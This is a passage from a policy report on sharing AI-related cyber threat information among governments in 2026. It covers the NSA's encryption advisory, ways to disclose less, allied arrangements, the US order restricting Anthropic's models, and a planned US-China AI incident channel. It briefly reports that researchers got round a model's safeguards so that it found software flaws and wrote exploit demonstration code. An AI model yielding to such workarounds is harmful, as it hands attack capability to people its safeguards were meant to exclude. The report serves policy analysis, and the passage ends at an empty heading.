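AI also does little to reveal facts that nobody can work out by reasoning. A model that may rediscover a mathematical weakness still can't deduce the name of an informant in a ransomware gang or which phone an intelligence service is tapping. For such facts, *r* depends on ordinary spying and carelessness, and the case for secrecy is about as strong as it was before AI. AI may make partial disclosure riskier, because a model can help outsiders piece together a secret from hints.

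### The encryption warnings of December 2026

At the start of December 2026, officials urged organisations to replace some of their encryption but did not say what was wrong with it. AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

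Officials could withhold the attack because engineers can replace an encryption method without knowing what is wrong with it, whereas they can't patch a flaw without knowing what it is. The advice was public, so it could also protect people in rival countries. If the attack is practical, publishing it at once would have put slower organisations at risk for years, because replacement is slow. An executive order in June had given US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

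But the NSA's advice contained clues about the weakness. On the day it appeared, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He noticed that the NSA had told operators to check their systems for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, while accepting RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum computing. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin read the guidance in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

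They may be wrong, because none of the methods on the NSA's list was approved for these networks, so the list may partly repeat old rules. If they are right, attackers now know where to look, which could considerably shorten the search for anyone with a capable AI model.

The vagueness also confused defenders. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which still allowed RSA for the time being.

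*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) makes the fullest case against this kind of secrecy. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise silence, so the public can't get an independent assessment. NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards, did not name any affected methods in its statement. Soghoian fears a rushed, expensive upgrade that could take down important systems. He also thinks the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

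Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the affected methods. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and the agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

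Another theory, put forward by Wang (2026) in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, is that the NSA already knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves and stopped keeping it secret once AI models could find it too. This would be a striking example of a rising *r*, but it is speculation. Wang points out that the NSA left these curves off a list of approved methods in 2015. However, the agency was publicly preparing for quantum computers at the time, which is a more ordinary explanation. Whitehouse also described the discovery as new, which counts somewhat against the theory.

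Withholding the attack itself seems defensible for a limited time, since a replacement already exists and, by Whitehouse's estimate, protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Withholding the names of the affected methods is harder to defend. If Valsorda guessed them correctly on the first day, the secrecy did little to hinder skilled attackers and left ordinary operators unsure what to replace first. Secrecy also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and could decrypt later. Bellovin notes that this matters more to a government that must keep secrets for 75 years than to someone with an old shopping history.

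That week Anthropic was more open about a separate discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It showed the attack to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it on 30 November. The outside experts concluded that it did not threaten cryptography in use. *H* in the test above was therefore small. Publication carried little risk, and it let anyone check the work.

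### Ways to reveal less

**Tiers of access** give the full secret to a few parties and only advice to the rest, as in the encryption case. Some people propose similar tiers for biological data. Suppose that 5 of the 40 parties in the earlier example receive the secret and 35 receive advice that gives each of them 0.6 units of protection instead of 1. If each copy of the advice has a 0.2% chance of revealing the secret, sharing prevents 26 units of damage and adds about 16 units of expected damage, even with *r* at zero. If that chance is 1%, the added damage rises to about 36 units and sharing fails the test. Tiers work only if the advice reveals very little, so a government should ask outsiders who don't know the secret to try to guess it from a draft.

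Governments can also **share methods instead of findings**. A government can give a rival the software that runs hacking tests and let the rival test its own models. Bucknall and colleagues mention two such tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which an international network of AI safety institutes used in a joint pilot exercise. The software need not contain the sensitive test questions or the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities. Sharing methods suits slow work such as agreeing on how to measure danger, but it is too slow for warning of an attack in progress, because the recipient would have to discover the problem for itself.

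**Stripping out sources** means removing the informant, the intercepted call or the victim's name before passing on a warning. This works well for an internet address, but less well for a claim that a group plans to attack a port next week. The recipient can't judge how reliable the claim is, and if only four people knew of the plan, attackers who learn of the warning will have few suspects. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar dilemma in arms control, where a state that publishes evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next violation.

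Neutral intermediaries could inspect the evidence and report only a conclusion. In principle, this removes the trade-off between transparency and security, but both sides have to believe that the intermediary is impartial and hasn't been infiltrated. The United States infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gives states good reason for doubt. An intermediary that stored many governments' secrets would also be an attractive target, so it should examine evidence on the owner's premises and keep no copies.

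**Cryptographic checks** reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why, so a researcher could in principle prove that a program contains a serious flaw without showing where it is. There is a simpler test for a company that claims to have broken a type of encryption. Outsiders could set up encryption of that type with a secret key that only they hold, and the company could prove its claim by recovering the key. This would keep the method secret but reveal which type of encryption was weak, and it would work only if the attack was practical to carry out.

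Two governments could also use a technique called private set intersection to compare their lists of suspicious internet addresses and learn only which ones appear on both. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would protect the lists less, because the older IPv4 format has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a computer could quickly hash them all and look up the matches. Even with private set intersection, a dishonest partner could add guesses to its own list to find out what the other side knows.

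These checks resemble the sensor at the missile factory, which was useful because inspectors had only one narrow question to answer. The checks can confirm that a flaw exists or that two countries have seen the same attacker. But a software maker needs the details to repair the flaw, so somebody has to trust it with them.

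## What do allied governments share, and what do they withhold?

Allied governments exchange warnings about AI threats and test methods fairly freely, share test results more selectively, and disagree about access to the most capable models. The disagreement matters because American companies make the models that are best at finding software flaws, and in 2026 the US government twice moved to keep new models from its allies.

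### Warnings among the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose intelligence services have worked together since the early Cold War. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to company leaders. They predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months, not years. They advised companies to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for break-ins, though they acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

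The warning contained no test results and no indicators of compromise. A security manager can use it to ask the board for repair money, but a utility with an intruder on its network couldn't use it to work out what to look for. The agencies exchange more in private. Britain's NCSC, for example, learned of the encryption discovery of December 2026 from its American partner through classified channels, while the public got only vague advice.

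The five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they discussed which characteristics of an AI model might warrant extra government scrutiny. They also compared lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, and promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models".

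The ministers did not publish the characteristics they discussed, and they did not define "timely". With an agreed list of characteristics, an AI company would face one set of criteria instead of five, and each government would know when to alert the others.

### The G7 and the network of AI institutes

The national cyber agencies of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) meet in a working group, which France hosted in Paris on 27 May 2026. *G7* (2026), a summary by the French agency ANSSI, lists AI among the group's priorities, along with post-quantum cryptography, telecommunications and the security of small firms. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes itself as a platform for coordination and information sharing. An agency with an urgent warning would more likely telephone its counterpart than wait for a meeting.

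G7 leaders discussed frontier AI at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes their agreement on "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. In the text published by the G7 Information Centre, the leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate". The expert group, which is separate from the working group, consists mainly of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, so it may help banks more than hospitals or water companies.

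A third group consists of the state institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, set up what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. An exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, including on hacking.

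The main purpose of these exercises is to compare methods. If two institutes get different scores for the same model on the same task, the cause may be how they worded the instructions or how many attempts they allowed. They need to resolve such differences before a British finding that a model is dangerous can persuade officials in Tokyo to act. Using an open-weight model avoids arguments about access, but it limits what governments can learn about the next threat, because the most capable models are usually closed and the most useful time to test them is before release. Testing a closed model before release requires the company's cooperation.

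### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI.

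In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The signatories therefore do not include the government that American AI companies usually inform first. OpenAI and Anthropic could warn the other signatories directly, but they would not have the protection of the 2015 US information-sharing law.

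The Paris Call is not legally binding and sets no deadlines or penalties. The French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Some of its promises are still fairly specific. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control". That wording excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

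The language on warnings is vaguer. The signatories committed to information sharing and early warning systems in general, but not to reporting any particular kind of incident. They only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could therefore withhold a particular warning and still argue that it had met its commitments.

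| Arrangement | Warnings | Test methods | Test results | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Secret details, general public advice | Lessons from exercises | None in the joint statements | Ministers promised "timely access" |
| G7 | Through cyber agencies and finance officials | Leaders promised common standards | Leaders promised impartial evaluations | Leaders discussed it at Evian |
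| Network of institutes | Not its purpose | Joint exercises | Some, in public reports | Each institute makes its own arrangements |
| Paris Call | General commitment, no specific duties | Signatories promised a common framework | Signatories promised the non-sensitive findings | Outside testers "where appropriate" |

The Five Eyes' warnings and the institutes' joint exercises are the clearest evidence of actual exchange. The promises in the table all date from June 2026 or later, so it is too early to judge them. The access column contains the least, although access may be what a government most needs to find the flaws in its own hospitals' software.

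### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Many of them worked in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic required each one to meet its security conditions first. It estimated that a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people.

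President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the order invited developers to voluntarily give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for cyber defence.

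On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. It said the order did not affect its other models, so organisations that used the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep it. When the Five Eyes agencies urged companies on 22 June to use AI for their defence, neither of the newer versions was available in any of the five countries.

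The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile actors, particularly Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies, could use such a trick to turn the public version into a hacking tool. This fear had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. A trick that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given anyone with an account abilities that Anthropic meant only for selected defenders.

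Anthropic argued that this trick did much less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

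This account comes from the company whose product the government had just stopped, and it can't be checked against the government's letter, which gave no details of its concern. The two sides had also been quarrelling for months, which makes it harder to tell how far the order was about security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

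Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to control it. The order treated an engineer at a French power company like a Russian intelligence officer, but it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell users' nationalities apart. A check on each organisation's identity, purpose and security, like the one Anthropic already required of its Glasswing partners, would have matched the risk more closely.

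The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

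Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious ways around their safeguards, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. It made no similar promise to allied governments in the same announcement. If the Artex attackers had used Claude to target a Dutch port, the US government might have received the report first, and the Dutch government would have relied on the US or Anthropic to warn it early.

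### The allies' complaint and the "trusted partners" idea

The order came three days before the Evian summit, where European leaders asked for access to the American models. Macron argued that cutting foreigners off was bad for American business because nobody would buy US AI that might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that European and American financial systems are interconnected. An unrepaired flaw in a European bank can therefore cause losses in New York.

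G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The stated purpose was to strengthen defences against rivals such as China. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the leaders held these talks mainly with Lutnick.

If Washington shared the model with a country such as Germany, German officials could decide which hospitals and utilities needed it most, and would share the blame if somebody misused it. If Washington instead shared it directly with companies, it could vet each one. That would give Washington tighter control, but it would take longer and leave the German government with little say.

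Macron expected progress within weeks, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the US government also called them "trusted partners". On 1 July, 12 weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos. In the meantime it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). As of early December, no government seems to have announced a formal scheme for allied countries.

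### Britain's testers lose and regain access

The second dispute concerned Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Leading AI companies had voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, and AISI had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and released it only to some American organisations. A month earlier, the American government had joined its Five Eyes partners in promising timely access.

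A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a US power company's software. Each additional person with access to the model could exploit or leak the flaw, so it makes sense to let the power company look first. But British and German power companies may have the same flaw in their software, and they also need time to fix it.

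The June executive order suggests at most 30 days for the government's own testing. That would be a short wait for ordinary software, but it is long here because open-weight models have recently needed only four to seven months to catch up. If American defenders could start on the first day and allied defenders only after 30 days, the allies would lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

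The US government reversed its request within weeks, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, attributes the news to the Telegraph, a British newspaper. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reports don't make clear whether the Americans still get to test each model first. AISI's December tests of OpenAI's models, with the safeguards switched off, suggest that cooperation with at least that company has recovered.

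Britain was in a strong position to ask for access because AISI builds some of the hardest hacking tests in the world, and American officials find its results useful too. A country without such an institute has less to offer in return. Allies who want access may gain more from building one than from signing another declaration, though an institute needs scarce skills and a lot of money.

### Depending on one supplier or building at home

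Both disputes strengthened the case in Europe for "sovereign" AI, meaning models and computers that a foreign government can't switch off. The European Commission plans AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars in programmes that G7 members have launched to reduce their dependence on the United States. That total is only a rough guide to AI spending, since two of the programmes named, France's PROQCIMA and Britain's ProQure, are for quantum computing. Critics quoted by Stargardter say Europe remains years behind its American rivals.

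Buying from several American companies would only partly protect an ally, because they all answer to the same government. In June, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request. Still, the Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, which shows that a second supplier can help during a dispute with the first.

A government could instead keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody abroad can withdraw it. The model would be some months behind the best closed ones but still useful for much of the work. Many organisations have old, simple flaws in their systems, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 found the ones described in the Amazon report. An open-weight model would be less useful against a rival using a stronger model to find flaws that weaker ones miss.

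Sovereign models also add to the danger that allies are trying to contain, because every additional highly capable model gives thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If that is true of the richest American companies, a new European developer would probably be no safer. Europe could therefore become more exposed to Russia and China if it builds its own models to rely less on the United States.

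In practice, the allies are trying to do both. In late June, while Washington was restricting allies' access to models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from that approach, but his description fits how allied governments have behaved in 2026 fairly well.

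Promising notice might be easier than either course. Washington could agree that, except in an emergency, it would give allied governments a few weeks' warning before cutting off a model, and would exempt their hospitals and utilities. This wouldn't help if the US government considered every case an emergency, as it apparently did on 12 June, but it would at least force officials to consider the damage a sudden shutdown does to allied defenders.

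### Countries outside the clubs

Countries outside these groups mainly receive what the groups publish, such as the Five Eyes' advice and AISI's test reports. Software patches are probably more valuable to them. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a user in Nairobi can install the new version as soon as a user in Ottawa can. Many of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June also supply countries that have no partner in the project.

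But a patch only helps with software that somebody has checked. A Silicon Valley company won't check a tax system written by a local firm in Ghana or Peru, and the government that runs it can't use a restricted model to look for flaws itself. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With the new partners, Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number. Fable 5 is open to far more people, but its safeguards deliberately block much of this security work.

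Some of these countries have a limited role in the clubs. Kenya helped found the network of AI institutes, India attended the Evian summit as a guest, and Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. None of these roles guarantees early warning or access to a restricted model. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls on such technology instead of having them "imposed".

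If the signatories keep their promise to build a public repository, the Paris Call could give outsiders test tools and comparable results. Outsiders would still lack the sensitive findings, which are the most likely to show how a model could break into a power grid. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, so this would give some of the largest countries outside the allied groups a say. It also includes China and Russia, so members are more likely to agree on how to test a model than to share what the tests reveal.

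## Can the United States and China warn each other of AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line with named contacts and set procedures that either government can use to tell the other about an urgent AI incident. By early December neither had announced when the channel would open or who would answer it. A working channel could help prevent either government from mistaking a criminal attack or a malfunction for an act of war, but several earlier lines between the two governments failed when they were needed.

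### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or project. Both sides called it constructive, but the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on AI chips.

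The two delegations were also poorly matched. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Several Chinese technical ministries took part, but the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania was in charge.

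The Trump administration showed little interest in resuming the talks until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" while the two countries were competing. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

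### The September agreement

Bessent led the American side when talks resumed. In Manhattan on 20 September, he proposed an alert system for AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks, before they began, as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, placed them within the two countries' trade consultations.

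China was slow to confirm the emergency line that Bessent had described. When a reporter asked on 24 September whether Beijing had agreed to it, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to an earlier statement on the trade talks and to the department responsible (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026).

The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

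| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

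"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese text. The difference would matter only if someone took the term literally, because a channel limited to incidents involving AI smarter than people would not cover most of the models that criminals use today. Neither text defines an incident, and the two governments could avoid the problem by agreeing on a definition.

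The Chinese text also mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. During the visit, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This suggests that China accepts deliberate misuse, and not only malfunctions, as a subject for the talks.

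The two governments disagree about where the talks should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement, Guo welcomed talks with Washington but repeated China's view that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). The governments don't need to settle this disagreement to use a channel that only carries warnings.

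An alleged near miss shows why the channel could also help with accidents. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, recounts a CNN report of 18 September that a chatbot used by American military analysts in the spring of 2026 wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. According to Reuters, the two governments were already planning the talks by 4 September, two weeks before the CNN report that the commentary suggests prompted the agreement.

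### What is known by December

On 11 November Bessent described the channel as still in development. It would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the governments to share good practices for testing models before release. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

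Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese account mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue session due that month, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC of a separate understanding that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding also wouldn't help a hospital under attack by criminals. The leaders' next chance to settle the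 details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Competing proposals

American researchers have proposed several ways to organise such contacts, including two from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. In the first, Karson and Koh propose a narrow, voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies, for sharing urgent technical facts. It would create no enforceable duties.

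Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The two countries would use the dialogue to define AI incidents, share information routinely, write procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards.

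In the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) favours a hotline for both civilian and military systems. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American military drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US might want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the drone's behaviour is unintended. The governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. Ruhl also suggests advance notice of major training runs, comparing this to a rule that required American companies to notify their own government. Trump revoked that rule in 2025, which has made the suggestion harder to carry out.

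MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest arrangement, in which technical officials would meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks. Neither government would make its own actions conditional on the other's. The two might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

| Proposal | Main task | Who takes part | Likely weak point |
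|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Send urgent notices | Civilian agencies | Either side can stay silent |
| Godek and Elmgren | Meet regularly, agree definitions and procedures | Officials, industry and military cyber specialists | More participants give politicians more to cancel |
| Ruhl | Connect leaders or militaries in a crisis | Existing or new hotlines | Chinese officials have ignored existing lines |
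| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange technical practice | Senior officials and technical experts | It offers little during an attack |

These proposals are largely compatible. The channel needs definitions, which the other proposals could provide, and specialists who meet twice a year are more likely to trust each other's messages. If the governments can adopt only one proposal at first, a narrow channel would be the most useful against an attack in progress, while the technical exchange would be the easiest to sustain.

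Chinese scholars have also supported contact, though they emphasise different things. Xiao Qian and colleagues worry that it is difficult to tell a malfunction from an attack. That difficulty is a reason to send notices before anyone knows the cause. Ruhl quotes Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who sees the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a good model. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the current talks will probably focus on export controls and the governance of models. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, want to keep export controls out of the talks.

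### What should trigger a notice?

Bessent's description covers incidents involving either country's models. But victims often can't tell which model, if any, the attackers are using, so under a strict reading no one could send a notice until someone had identified the model.

The US proposal in September instead covered incidents that count as national security threats. This would leave each government to decide what threatens it, and according to the Huxiu commentary, the two sides have not settled who makes that judgement. A government embarrassed by an accident could decide that the accident didn't qualify.

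Karson and Koh base the trigger on danger instead. Their definition covers discrete events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which threaten life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. For attacks, it would help to add that a reasonable suspicion of AI involvement is enough. The governments could then test the definition on past cases. They might agree that an attack on hospitals in two countries qualifies and that the deletion of one company's database doesn't.

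Karson and Koh also exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state. They think these belong in other channels, because the officials at each end would otherwise spend their time arguing about blame. This seems sensible for a case such as the Artex espionage campaign, which CrowdStrike linked to China, since few governments would ask the suspected attacker for help.

The exclusion is harder to apply when nobody knows who is responsible. A government could also avoid sharing information by accusing the other side early. The two governments could agree that notices will continue until the sender formally blames the recipient's government, and that sending one implies nothing about who is responsible. After an accusation, they could still use the line to share facts that protect patients or prevent accidental escalation.

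### Who should answer, and how fast?

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American end of the line, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and already works with the main American developers. They suggest that the foreign ministry handle the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. The regulator could lead instead, which would put technical staff closer to the line. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones.

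Trade officials have led the talks in 2026. The Fudan analysis describes this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often and have had fairly stable contacts. But trade negotiators can't judge whether an AI model broke into a hospital's network, and they are also arguing over tariffs. Trade officials could keep political oversight and leave urgent messages to a technical office.

Even the right agencies may lack the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". A Chinese duty officer who needs a senior leader's permission to acknowledge a message will reply slowly, however good the equipment is.

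The governments could authorise duty officers in advance to confirm receipt of a warning and answer a short list of factual questions. They might reasonably aim to acknowledge a warning within 30 minutes and have specialists speak to each other within two hours. Both governments would need staff and interpreters on duty at all hours, since working hours in Washington and Beijing barely overlap. Karson and Koh also recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies, which would show whether the contacts still answer.

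Companies will often have the best information, but they don't need to speak to the other government themselves. An American developer could tell CAISI what it saw, and CAISI could decide what to pass on. This protects customers' records and avoids asking a private company to conduct diplomacy. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the slower work of writing definitions and reviewing incidents, where their knowledge would be useful and a leak would do less harm. Chinese developers would have less to report about many attacks, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

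### A first notice about an attack on hospitals

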